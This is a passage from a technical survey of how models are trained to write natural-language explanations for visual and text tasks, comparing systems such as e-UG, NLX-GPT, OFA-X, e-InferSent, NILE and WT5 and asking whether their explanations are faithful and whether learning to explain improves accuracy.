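PJ-X and the explainer by Wu and Mooney learned to write from only a few tens of thousands of sentences. In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) instead started from GPT-2, a language model already trained on web text. Their RationaleVT Transformer gives GPT-2 visual information from one of three other models. An object detector finds things such as cups and chairs, a situation recogniser identifies the main activity and who takes part in it, and a third model predicts what happened before, what will happen next and what people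 intend. GPT-2 receives this information either as words or as lists of numbers.

The generator also receives the correct answer. This set-up has no answering model, so the generator's text can't describe how one reached an answer. Marasović and colleagues were studying whether the generator could write a good justification for an answer it was given.

The visual information helped only modestly. On Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a set of questions about film scenes, crowd workers judged that 53% of the explanations from GPT-2 without visual input supported the answer, compared with 61% for the best version with visual input and 87% for human explanations. When the workers judged the text-only explanations without seeing the image, the figure rose to 71%. The 18-point difference comes from explanations that seem reasonable but don't fit the image.

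For entailment cases in an early version of e-SNLI-VE, every kind of visual information made the explanations worse. This is partly due to the training sentences. One caption says that a brown dog is jumping after a tennis ball, and the human explanation for "A dog plays with a tennis ball" is that jumping is how he plays. The model receives the photograph instead of the caption, so it is unlikely to build its explanation around the word "jumping".

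*e-ViL* reconnected GPT-2 to an answering model. Its system, e-UG, uses UNITER, a transformer that processes the question's words and the image's regions together and produces a list of numbers for each one that reflects its context. UNITER predicts the answer, and GPT-2 then generates the explanation from these lists, the question and the predicted answer. GPT-2 therefore receives UNITER's final representations of individual words and regions, which are more detailed than the single combined list that PJ-X passes to its LSTM.

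The benchmark also gave researchers a common way to rate explanations. Crowd workers first answer the question themselves, then judge whether each explanation justifies the answer. "Yes" counts as 1, "weak yes" as ⅔, "weak no" as ⅓ and "no" as 0. Workers rate explanations only when the model's answer is correct. The overall score is the average rating multiplied by task accuracy, which avoids favouring a model that answers few questions correctly but explains those answers well.

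e-UG had the highest average rating of the four models, 68.5, against 62.8 for RationaleVT and 79.3 for the human explanations. Raters marked 15.9% of its explanations as untrue to the image, compared with 20.4% for RationaleVT. Its explanations were no better at giving a sufficient reason, however, and raters found about a quarter of them lacking in justification, as they did for the other models. In one example, e-UG had to explain why a photograph contradicts the hypothesis "The people are flying kites at the beach". It wrote: "People cannot be flying kites while they are standing on a street." The street does rule out the beach, but it doesn't stop anyone from flying a kite.

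The benchmark also showed that automatic scores correlate only weakly with human ratings. Across 3,566 generated explanations, the rank correlation between BLEU-4 and the human ratings was 0.37 on VQA-X, 0.14 on e-SNLI-VE and 0.04 on VCR. The small differences in BLEU-4 between versions of PJ-X, or between Wu and Mooney's versions, are therefore little evidence of which explanations people would prefer.

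### One network for the answer and the explanation

*NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) removed the separate answering model. A frozen image encoder, CLIP, turns the photograph into lists of numbers. A smaller version of GPT-2 takes these and the question as input and generates the answer and explanation as a single sequence, such as "yes because the ground is wet and people are using umbrellas". The usual word-by-word loss covers both parts. The language model was first trained to caption images, then trained on the explanation datasets.

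NLX-GPT is smaller and faster than e-UG, with 182 million parameters instead of 277 million and about 55 milliseconds per example instead of 929. Its explanations were rated 83.2 on VQA-X, against 71.5 for e-UG. On e-SNLI-VE, its explanations were rated slightly lower than e-UG's, at 67.4 against 68.9, and its task accuracy was more than five points lower. The two models' accuracies on VQA-X, 83.1% for NLX-GPT and 80.5% for e-UG, can't be fairly compared, because Sammani and colleagues gave full credit for any answer that a human annotator had listed, while the usual score gives some of those answers only partial credit.

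Their comparison table also includes a version of GPT-2 that receives only the question and the answer, not the image. On e-SNLI-VE, it scored within six CIDEr points of e-UG, whose generator receives UNITER's representations. The scores were 80.4 for GPT-2 alone, 81.7 for RationaleVT and 85.9 for e-UG.

OFA-X takes the merger further. Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training*, built it from OFA, a transformer already trained on many tasks involving images and text. One encoder reads the image and the question together, and one decoder writes the answer, the word "because" and the explanation. They fine-tuned this network on each dataset without adding parts for explanations, and also trained a version on all three datasets at once.

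| Explanations | Study | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | *e-ViL* | 65.4 | 59.6 | 52.7 |
| Wu and Mooney's model | *e-ViL* | 63.2 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| RationaleVT | *e-ViL* | 67.1 | 59.4 | 61.8 |
| e-UG | *e-ViL* | 71.5 | 68.9 | 65.1 |
| Written by people | *e-ViL* | 84.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 |
| OFA-X, one dataset | Plüster and colleagues | 89.5 | 85.7 | 68.9 |
| OFA-X, all three datasets | Plüster and colleagues | 87.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |
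| Written by people | Plüster and colleagues | 89.9 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

On VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE, OFA-X's explanations matched the human ones. When raters compared the two on VQA-X, 44% preferred the model's explanation, 31% preferred the human one, and the rest had no preference. Plüster and colleagues take this mainly as a sign that the field needs better datasets. The human explanations in e-SNLI-VE are especially easy to match because most of them explain a caption instead of the photograph.

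The two sets of ratings in the table are hard to compare because raters in the later study seem to have been more generous. They gave the human explanations for VCR 87.6 points, about ten more than raters in the earlier study did. This affects the claim that OFA-X beats e-UG on all three datasets. On VCR, e-UG scored 12 points below the human explanations in its own study, while OFA-X scored 19 points below when trained only on VCR and 10 points below when trained on all three datasets. OFA-X's lead on the other two datasets is large enough to remain after adjusting for the difference between raters.

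The ratings also don't measure faithfulness, which Wu and Mooney's model was designed to improve. Raters see the image, the answer and the sentence, so they can't tell whether the sentence names the objects that affected the answer. The model scored slightly below PJ-X on two of the three datasets.

*Uni-NLX* extends the single-network design to seven tasks. Sammani and Deligiannis kept the same kind of image encoder and small GPT-2, and wrote every example as a question, an answer and an explanation. Image classification, for instance, becomes the question "What category is this?" One set of weights then replaces seven separate models, with similar text scores overall. On VQA-X, CIDEr fell from 110.6 for the specialised model to 97.8, while on explanations of ImageNet categories it rose from 107.4 to 117.2.

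The training targets for those ImageNet explanations also came from a different source, ChatGPT. Sammani and Deligiannis gave it the names of 1,000 categories, asked for 50 descriptions of each, and attached each description to three training photographs that ChatGPT had not seen. For a picture of a robin, the trained model wrote that the bird "measures about 9-11 inches in length", which nobody could determine from the image. The 2016 bird explainer that received only the species had the same weakness, but here it comes from the training data.

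### Does sharing a network make the explanation faithful?

Sammani and colleagues argue that an explanation is better connected to the reasoning behind an answer when the same network produces both. They write that the task model and the explainer in earlier systems are "completely independent", which disconnects the explanation from that reasoning. In NLX-GPT one network predicts the answer and explains it, so they call the explanation "intrinsic". Two years earlier, Marasović and colleagues had made a milder version of the argument, recommending systems that predict and explain together because their explanations are "more associated with" the model's reasoning.

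The description of earlier systems is too strong, since PJ-X and e-UG both pass the answering model's features to the explainer. But a shared network does provide better access to the answering model's activations. While a transformer writes the explanation, it can read the activations it computed at every earlier position, including those that produced the answer. A separate explainer has only the features its designers chose to pass along.

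The network does not necessarily use this access, because the training loss only rewards it for writing what a person wrote. Sammani and colleagues describe how a model can learn to answer "green" whenever a question asks about the colour of grass, without considering the image. If NLX-GPT did this and then wrote "because the lawn is green", its answer would come from a habit and its explanation from the picture or another habit. The same weights would produce both, and the loss would be low for both. Training would not teach the model to write "because the question mentioned grass", since the explanations people write are about the lawn.

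The NLX-GPT paper points out that the model can also explain another model's answer if that answer is appended to the question. Sammani and Deligiannis note the same option for Uni-NLX. Such an explanation can't describe how the other model reached its answer, because NLX-GPT has no access to that model's activations. Yet it has the same form as an explanation of NLX-GPT's own answer, and a reader couldn't tell the two apart. NLX-GPT may well do the same thing in both cases, which is to take the answer as given and write what a person would say in its support.

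Even when one network produces both the answer and the explanation, the two may not fit together. When asked whether it was raining in one photograph, NLX-GPT generated "no because the ground is wet and the sky is grey". Sammani and colleagues tested the fit by giving a separate language model the question and the explanation, then checking whether it could recover the answer. It recovered the answer from 78% of NLX-GPT's explanations on VQA-X and 73% on e-SNLI-VE, compared with 86% and 93% for human explanations. This test can expose a bad justification, but an explanation that passes may still be unrelated to how the network chose its answer.

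*Uni-NLX* contains both positions. Its main text says that merging the two models associates the explainer's reasoning with the prediction, and it describes a robin's red breast and black legs as features "influencing the prediction". But a footnote defines the explanations as supplementary information about the outcome, which fits the training better. A language model wrote the sentences about robins from the category name alone, and Sammani and Deligiannis did not test whether the colour of the legs affected any prediction.

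Plüster and colleagues are more cautious about their own results, noting that human ratings measure how plausible or persuasive an explanation is. They see a growing ethical problem in deploying models whose persuasive explanations may not be faithful. With the tests available, they could check some necessary conditions for faithfulness but couldn't rank models by it. Later researchers have altered the image to see whether the answer and the explanation change together.

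The general-purpose vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 mostly keep this design at a much larger scale. An image encoder supplies lists of numbers to a language model, which writes the answer and any explanation as one text. These models can explain an answer on request without special training on a dataset like VQA-X. Many also reason in words before they answer, an order that Sammani and Deligiannis mention when discussing an earlier system, Multimodal-CoT. Unlike NLX-GPT's explanations, this reasoning can affect the answer. But a model can still choose "green" based on the word "grass" rather than the image, then write several sentences about the lawn before giving its answer.

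## How are written explanations trained in language inference and text question answering?

Text-only models changed in the same way as visual ones. In 2018 a classifier passed its features to a separate text generator, and by 2020 one network wrote both the label and the explanation. Most of this work used two datasets of explanations written by crowd workers, e-SNLI for natural language inference and CoS-E for commonsense questions.

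### How people wrote the e-SNLI explanations

Camburu and colleagues recruited 6,325 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label. They highlighted the words they considered essential for the label, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. For a contradiction, they had to highlight something in both sentences. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, which stopped them from confusing the two sentences.

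Camburu and colleagues asked workers for explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" instead of "It cannot be inferred they are women". An explanation of an entailment had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise, while one reason was enough for the other two labels. The web page rejected very short answers and copies of either sentence, but some workers put both sentences into a formula, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers searched the dataset for close matches to a list of these formulas and had workers rewrite the 11% of explanations that matched.

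They also graded 1,000 random explanations by hand, giving partial credit when an explanation contained only some of the necessary reasons. The error rate was 9.62% overall, with 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral pairs. Workers often gave only one of several reasons for an entailment. Many entailment pairs also have a hypothesis that nearly repeats part of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

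Each e-SNLI worker wrote 86 explanations on average, with a standard deviation of 403, so a small group wrote a large share of the dataset. A model trained on e-SNLI therefore partly learns that group's writing habits.

### One list of numbers for the label and the explanation

Camburu and colleagues added an explanation generator to an existing classifier called InferSent and named the result e-InferSent. The classifier reads each sentence with a bidirectional LSTM, which goes through the words in both directions and produces 4,096 numbers at each word. For each of the 4,096 positions, it keeps the highest value found at any word. This gives one list for the premise, u, and one for the hypothesis, v. The model then joins four lists end to end:

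f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]

Suppose each sentence were represented by only two numbers, with u = (1, 0.2) and v = (0.9, 0.8). The absolute differences are (0.1, 0.6) and the products are (0.9, 0.16), so f = (1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.16). The real f has 16,384 numbers instead of eight. If the first number were higher for sentences that mention a person and the second for sentences that mention sleep, the small difference of 0.1 would indicate that both sentences mention a person, and the larger difference of 0.6 would indicate that only the hypothesis mentions sleep.

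A small classifier turns f into probabilities for the three labels. The explanation generator, a one-layer LSTM, starts from f and receives it again at every word. It also receives the label as the first word of its text. Both therefore have the same information about the two sentences, but they can use different parts of it. For example, the classifier might rely on v alone while the generator uses the differences between u and v.

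### Why the explanation loss needs a weight

Weighting the label loss by α and the explanation loss by 1 − α keeps the explanation loss from dominating the label loss. A classifier that gives each of the three labels a probability of one third has a label loss of ln 3, or 1.10. After training, e-InferSent had a perplexity of 10.58, meaning it was on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 10.58 equally likely words. Its loss per word was therefore ln 10.58, or 2.36. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) reports that the average e-SNLI explanation has 12.39 tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss for a typical explanation is therefore about 29, which is about 27 times the label loss of 1.10.

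The imbalance is even larger at the start of training. An untrained generator that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary of about 12,000 words has a loss of 9.4 per word, or 116 for the whole explanation. Both losses train the same sentence encoder, so without a weight, the explanation loss could cause most of the changes to the encoder.

Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6 because it gave the best label accuracy on validation data. With the figures above, the label contributes 0.6 × 1.10 = 0.66 to the loss and the explanation contributes 0.4 × 29 = 11.6. Label accuracy didn't suffer even though the explanation makes up most of the loss.

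### Answering first or explaining first

e-InferSent predicts the label, then explains it. For the opposite order, Camburu and colleagues removed the classifier from e-InferSent and trained the generator on explanations alone. They separately trained a second network to choose a label from the explanation, without access to the two original sentences. They built this version both with and without attention.

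Without attention, the generator has to work from a fixed summary of each sentence. With attention, it can return to individual words. Let d be the generator's current state and hₜ the encoder's numbers for word t. Camburu and colleagues compute a score for each word:

sₜ = tanh(W₁d) · tanh(W₂hₜ)

A softmax turns the scores into weights wₜ. The model uses the weighted sum of the words' representations, Σ wₜ tanh(W₃hₜ) (bias terms omitted), to help choose the next word of the explanation. It repeats this calculation for every word it writes, with separate weights for the premise and the hypothesis.

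| Model | Label accuracy | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU | Correct explanations where the label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent, no explanations | 84.01% | – | – | – |
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 10.58 | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict, no attention | 81.59% | 8.95 | 24.14 | 49.80% |
| Explain-then-predict, with attention | 81.71% | 6.10 | 27.58 | 64.27% |

Learning to explain did not measurably lower the predict-then-explain model's accuracy, since the difference of 0.05 points is smaller than the variation between training runs. But when the model predicted the correct label, only about a third of its explanations were correct. Generating the explanation before the label nearly doubled that share but lowered accuracy by about two points.

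These models differ in more than whether they predict or explain first. Camburu and colleagues selected the predict-then-explain model for its label accuracy and the other two for how well they predicted the words of explanations. The last column covers only the first 100 test pairs. The models with and without attention can be compared more directly because both explain first and were selected in the same way.

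In one of those test pairs, the premise is that three firefighters come out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are putting out a fire inside one. The predict-then-explain model labeled the pair "contradiction" and generated a garbled explanation about "putting out a fire station and putting out a fire at the same time". The model with attention correctly labeled it "neutral", with the explanation that the firefighters "may not be putting out a fire inside of the subway station".

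BLEU barely reflects these differences in correctness. Each test pair has three human explanations, so Camburu and colleagues scored the third against the other two and got 22.51. The predict-then-explain model scored 22.40 against the same two references, although most of its explanations were wrong. The model with attention scored five points higher than the human explanations. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers who use e-SNLI therefore tend to compare a random sample of 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

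### Explanations that give away the label

The explain-then-predict model depends on explanations containing enough information to identify the label. To check that they do, Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from human explanations alone, and it was correct 96.83% of the time. They concluded that when the explain-then-predict model gets a label right, there is more reason to trust that it did so for the right reasons.

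However, the form of an explanation can also reveal the label. An explanation that begins with "Just because" almost certainly belongs to a neutral pair, and one that ends with "at the same time" probably belongs to a contradiction. In one example, a photograph caption described three young men in hoods facing the camera, and the hypothesis was that they "pose for a picture". The correct label was "entailment", but the model with attention began its explanation with "Just because". The second network chose "neutral", probably because of those two words rather than the reason that followed.

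Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue against the explain-then-predict design because its explanations resemble post-hoc ones. They reason that the generator must infer the correct label before writing an explanation for it, so the second network only has to recognise which kind of explanation it has received. They cite contradictory explanations from the same model as support.

The accuracy figures fit this account. The second network predicts the wrong label for only about 3% of human explanations, yet the complete system gets 18% of labels wrong. Most of the system's errors therefore probably occur because the generator writes an explanation that fits the wrong label.

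### What a model can do without the premise

In natural language inference, a model can often choose the correct label from certain words in the hypothesis, without using the premise. This well-known shortcut arises in the original SNLI dataset because workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption and tended to reuse the same words for a given label. "Sleeping" and "nobody" appear mostly in contradictions, "outdoors" and "animal" in entailments, and "friends" in neutral hypotheses.

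Camburu and colleagues tested whether this shortcut also produces correct explanations. They trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and the other to write the explanation. On the first 100 test pairs, 66 labels were correct, but the explanations scored 6.83 points out of 100. They concluded that explanations are about ten times harder to get right this way.

This ratio overstates the difference, because explanations are harder to get right than labels even when the model has both sentences. On the same 100 pairs, the predict-then-explain model got 80 labels right, and its explanations scored about 28 points. Access to the premise raised the number of correct labels by about a fifth and the explanation score about fourfold. This suggests that a model can often predict the correct label without the premise but usually needs information from it to give a correct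 explanation.

A model can give a correct explanation even if it used the shortcut. Suppose the premise is "A woman is digging in her garden" and the hypothesis is "A woman is sleeping". A model could choose "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping", then read both sentences to write that nobody can dig and sleep at the same time. The explanation would be correct, but the model would have chosen the label without using the premise.

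Models can still use the shortcut of predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports 57.7% accuracy for one such model, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. *Reading Why* (2026) reports 64.8% for another, and found that a model with no access to word order can reach 77.79% when it has both the premise and the hypothesis.

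### CAGE: an explanation as extra input

Rajani and colleagues collected CoS-E to improve a model's answers to commonsense questions. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

Their system, CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), uses two pretrained language models. They trained GPT, a predecessor of GPT-2, to produce the human explanation from a prompt containing the question, the answer choices and the words "commonsense says". BERT, a model suited to classification, then scores each choice separately, using the question and GPT's explanation, and the system selects the choice with the highest score. Unlike the second network in Camburu and colleagues' design, BERT also receives the original question.

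On the first version of the dataset, which has three choices per question, validation accuracy rose from 63.8% for BERT alone to 72.6% with CAGE. On the test set, CAGE reached 64.7%, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier model. The gain disappeared on the second version, which has five choices, where CAGE scored 55.7% and BERT alone 56.7%. In some errors, BERT chose the wrong answer even though the explanation pointed to the right one. For a question about the main purpose of a bath, GPT wrote "to clean yourself", but BERT didn't choose "cleanness".

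Human explanations helped much more. When BERT received them during both training and validation, accuracy on the three-choice version reached 89.8%. Rajani and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because the writers had seen the correct answer, and 58% of the explanations contain it.

BERT's answers depended on the explanations. When Rajani and colleagues replaced the explanations for 50 questions with misleading ones, accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%. But the explanations don't describe how BERT used them. GPT gives BERT a possible reason before BERT has processed the question, and it never reads BERT's activations.

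For comparison, Rajani and colleagues also trained GPT to explain after receiving the answer, using a prompt that ended with the answer and the word "because". The explanations written with and without the answer were often identical or differed only in word order. Without seeing the question, people guessed the system's answer from either kind of explanation 42% of the time, and guessed the correct answer from human explanations 52% of the time. GPT may have produced much the same general statement about backpacks or knitting whether or not it had the answer.

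### NILE: one explanation for each label

Kumar and Talukdar wanted a system in which they could test whether the content of an explanation affected the label. They trained three copies of GPT-2, each on the e-SNLI explanations for one label. For every pair of sentences, one copy argues for entailment, one for contradiction and one for neutral, whatever the correct label is. A classifier based on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, then scores the explanations. In the simplest version, it reads the premise p, the hypothesis h and one explanation tₓ at a time:

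score(x) = W · F(p, h, tₓ)

where F is the output of RoBERTa's last layer after a further learned transformation. The label with the highest score wins, and its explanation becomes the system's explanation. If the classifier ignored the explanations, all three labels would get the same score, so it has to use them in some way.

But the classifier could use the explanations without relying on their meaning. It might detect from the phrase "at the same time" that it is scoring "contradiction", then compute the score from the two original sentences alone. To prevent this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the explanation had the right form but belonged to another sentence pair. For an entailment, the classifier had to score the real explanation higher than two random entailment explanations.

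They then tested the system by giving each pair a random explanation of the same form from elsewhere in the data. Without the additional training examples, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the classifier had barely used the content of the explanations. With those examples, it fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to random guessing.

The usual measures did not show this difference. Both versions had a test accuracy of about 91%, and five annotators judged about 81 or 82 of the first 100 explanations correct for each. A comparison system that chose the label without using any explanations, then displayed the explanation for that label, had 91.5% accuracy and 81 correct explanations. NILE's explanations were therefore no better than the comparison system's, but its design let Kumar and Talukdar test whether the label depended on them.

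The shuffling test is still fairly easy to pass. An explanation from another pair is usually about different people and objects, so a classifier could reject it because it mentions firefighters when the sentences are about a dog. A harder test would keep the topic and change only the reasoning. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their training does not rule out other biases.

### WT5: the label becomes another word

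Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, dropped the separate classifier and started from T5, a pretrained model that turns every language task into text generation. T5 writes the label as text instead of predicting it through a classification layer (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026, *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*). Narang and colleagues put the word "explain" before the input and trained the model to write the label, then "explanation:" and the human-written explanation. For inputs without "explain", the model learned to write only the label.

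Commonsense questions fit the same format, with the chosen answer in place of the label. The method needs no new layers and no α, because the usual word-by-word loss covers the whole output. With 11 billion parameters, WT5 gave these results:

| Dataset | Accuracy | BLEU | Explanations rated good: WT5 | Explanations rated good: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 92.3% | 33.7 | 90% | 78% |
| CoS-E | 82.7% | 5.17 | 30% | 16% |

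For the ratings, five people judged each of 100 examples per dataset, and an explanation counted as good if most of them thought it supported the label. When the premise described a person about to bowl and the hypothesis was that someone is napping, WT5 wrote that a person "cannot be napping and getting ready to roll a bowling ball" at once.

By this measure, WT5 wrote better explanations than the people it learned from, but the human explanations in CoS-E set a low standard. For a question about what you fill with ink to print, the human explanation for the answer "printer" is "health complications". When Narang and colleagues wrote their own explanations for CoS-E, they scored 0.51 BLEU against the dataset's explanations, a tenth of WT5's score. They suggest that WT5 scored high because it learned to reproduce quirks of the training explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues encountered such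 noisy explanations only in the five-choice version of CoS-E.

WT5 needed very few explanations to learn the task. Narang and colleagues kept all the labels but only 100 of the explanations in the e-SNLI training set, and the model still had a higher BLEU score than Camburu and colleagues' best model. On CoS-E, 100 explanations worked about as well as the full set. Pretraining must therefore have taught T5 most of what it needed to write plausible reasons, and the human explanations mainly taught it when to give reasons and in what style.

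Wiegreffe and colleagues used a smaller T5 to compare joint generation with a strict explain-then-predict design. One model wrote the answer and explanation together, while the other, which received no answers in training, wrote an explanation. The researchers then tested whether a separate T5, trained on human explanations, could recover the correct answer from each model's explanations.

| Source of the explanation | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three choices | CoS-E, five choices |
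|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Generated with the answer | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
| Generated without the answer | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |

Generating the answer first made little difference on e-SNLI but added about eight points on CoS-E. Even human explanations in CoS-E often leave the answer unclear, because their writers assumed the reader had the question. When Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave the recovery model the question, its accuracy with human explanations on the five-choice version rose from 68.63% to 80.84%. The same change added only one point on e-SNLI, where annotators had been asked to write explanations that make sense on their own.

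### No single representation to explain

The generator in e-InferSent gets all its information about the two sentences from f, so a researcher can replace f with the list from another sentence pair and check how the label and explanation change. CAGE and NILE pass sentences between separate models, and a researcher can run a similar test by editing those sentences.

WT5 has no such boundary. Like NLX-GPT, it can use everything it has computed for the input and the label as it writes the explanation, but training judges the explanation only by how well it matches the one a person wrote. The representations are spread across many layers, and the method doesn't specify which of them the explanation should describe.

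Narang and colleagues recognise this limit, calling their method a surface-level improvement in interpretability and warning that the model could invent a reasonable-sounding explanation. Luo and colleagues similarly note that people often prefer the explanations given by large unified models for images and text, but that it is hard to determine whether those explanations are faithful.

### What current language models do instead

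Researchers still train T5 on e-SNLI to write a label and then a reason, as Sun did in 2026. But general-purpose language models, like vision-language models, no longer need this training. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) listed prompting a large model with a few worked examples as the main alternative. For e-SNLI, *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) asks a model for numbered reasoning steps that end in a label. One version of the prompt also includes the correct label, so the resulting text looks like reasoning towards an answer that the model was given at the start.

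Many current models also learn to reason before answering through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an early example, R1-Zero. Its training used no human-written reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with reasoning followed by an answer. A response earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. The training program then compared each reward r with the others in the group:

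A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format but only four have the correct answer. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct response gets A = 1.73 and an incorrect one gets −0.58. Training makes the correct responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. On problems from a US mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

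This removes the pressure to imitate human explanations, which shaped every system from e-InferSent to WT5. But every correct response in the right format receives the same reward, whether or not the written steps produced the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that such training never requires the model's description of itself to be accurate.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. Performance fell slightly, but the company kept the reward because people preferred the more readable text.

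## Does learning to explain make the model better at its task?

When a task model and an explainer train together, the explanation loss changes the layers they share, so learning to explain could change how well the model does its task. The model might become more accurate, both on data like its training data and on data from a new source. It might also learn representations that are more useful for other tasks, and rely less on misleading cues, such as the word "sleeping" in a hypothesis. A frozen task model can't improve in these ways because its weights stay the same.

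### Why an explanation could help

A model can usually predict a label from little information. For the woman digging in her garden, the word "sleeping" in the hypothesis is enough to predict a contradiction, but to explain it the model also needs to know that she is digging. The explanation loss therefore trains the shared layers to keep details that they could discard if the model were trained only on labels.

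Joint training keeps updating the model after it has learned the label, because it adds the explanation's error signal to the label's. With a softmax output, the error signal at the score of the correct choice is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives to that choice. Once the model gives the correct label, "contradiction", a probability of 0.98, the label's signal is only −0.02. An explanation word with a probability of 0.1 still produces a signal of −0.9.

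Each of the four gains depends on some version of this mechanism. The extra details could correct some wrong answers, or help with other tasks that need information the labels left out. The model could do better on new data if the reasons people give hold across datasets and the shortcuts don't. It could also rely less on misleading cues if explanations direct the shared layers to features people consider relevant.

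### Accuracy on questions about photographs

Li, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *VQA-E*, reported higher accuracy after adding explanations to VQA v2, a visual question answering dataset whose photographs come with five captions each. They generated the explanations automatically. A program represented each word as a list of numbers and scored how well each caption matched the question. For every question word w, it found the most similar caption word c:

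S(question, caption) = average over w of max over c of ½(1 + cos(w, c))

It scored the answer the same way, averaged the two scores and kept the best caption. Suppose the question is "What is the boy holding?", the answer is "kite" and the best caption is "A boy in a red shirt stands on a beach". The program turns the question and answer into the statement "The boy is holding a kite", then merges the grammatical trees of the statement and caption where they share a word. The result might be "A boy in a red shirt holding a kite stands on a beach".

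Li and colleagues discarded explanations with a similarity score below 0.6, which left 269,786 of the 658,111 question–answer pairs. The method worked for 90% of questions that began "what sport is" but only 4% of those that began "do you", because captions rarely give evidence for subjective answers.

The model combines the question and the photograph into one list of numbers, h. A classifier uses h to choose the answer, and an LSTM uses it to write the explanation. The table gives accuracy on the validation set for three kinds of image features.

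| Image features | Trained on answers | Trained on answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One list for the whole image, no attention | 57.26% | 57.92% |
| Grid of image patches, with attention | 59.25% | 60.57% |
| Detected objects, with attention | 61.78% | 63.51% |

Li and colleagues think that learning to explain discourages a model from guessing the answer from the question alone. If a model can guess an answer without the photograph, its label loss falls close to zero and it learns little from that example, but it still needs the photograph to write the explanation. This account fits the larger gains for the versions with attention and Park and colleagues' finding that learning to explain improves a model's attention map.

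The content of the text also mattered. When Li and colleagues replaced each explanation with a different caption of the same photograph, accuracy fell to 58.74%, three points lower than with no explanations, so learning to describe the image did not by itself improve accuracy. Using the best-matching caption alone gave 62.18%, a gain of 0.4 points. Most of the full 1.7-point gain came from merging in the statement. Because the statement repeats the answer, part of the gain may come from training the model on the answer twice.

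Studies of text have found less benefit. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) list four earlier projects that trained models to write explanations, including e-SNLI and WT5, and report that none improved task performance. They call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without getting better or worse at the task.

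### Representations for other tasks and new data

Camburu and colleagues also tested whether training on explanations had improved their model's sentence encoder, the part that turns a sentence into 4,096 numbers. They froze the encoder and used its output for ten other tasks, such as judging reviews and detecting paraphrases. They compared it with an encoder trained on labels alone, training each five times.

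The control was another encoder, whose text generator had to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of writing an explanation. If generating any extra text helped, this encoder would improve too. The table shows the five tasks on which explanations made a statistically significant difference.

| Task | Labels only | With explanations | With reproduced sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion polarity (accuracy) | 88.46 | 88.78 | 88.16 |
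| Paraphrase detection (F1) | 82.74 | 83.24 | 82.48 |
| Relatedness of two sentences (correlation) | 0.887 | 0.890 | 0.880 |
| Similarity of two sentences (rank correlation) | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Subjective or objective (accuracy) | 92.46 | 92.14 | 91.72 |

Explanations helped on the first four tasks and hurt on the last. The improvements are real but tiny, half a point or less on the tasks scored as percentages. The control, which was trained to reproduce sentences, was significantly worse than the labels-only encoder on six of the ten tasks and better on two. Reproducing a sentence requires the encoder to keep nearly every word, so keeping more information doesn't improve a representation by itself. Explanations may have helped because they single out the details that connect the two sentences.

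To test transfer, Camburu and colleagues applied the model trained on e-SNLI to two other natural language inference datasets without further training. On MultiNLI, which covers many kinds of written and spoken English, accuracy was 57.0% without explanations and 57.16% with them. On SICK-E, it was 53.27% without explanations and 53.54% with them. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

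The explanations transferred even less well. On the first 100 test pairs from MultiNLI, only 1.92% of the explanations were correct where the model had predicted the right label, and most were nonsense or off-topic. On SICK-E, the figure was 30.64%. The model had learned to explain pairs built from photograph captions, and it explained other kinds of text poorly. There is therefore little reason to think that those explanations taught it general principles of inference.

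### Learning a category from a few pictures

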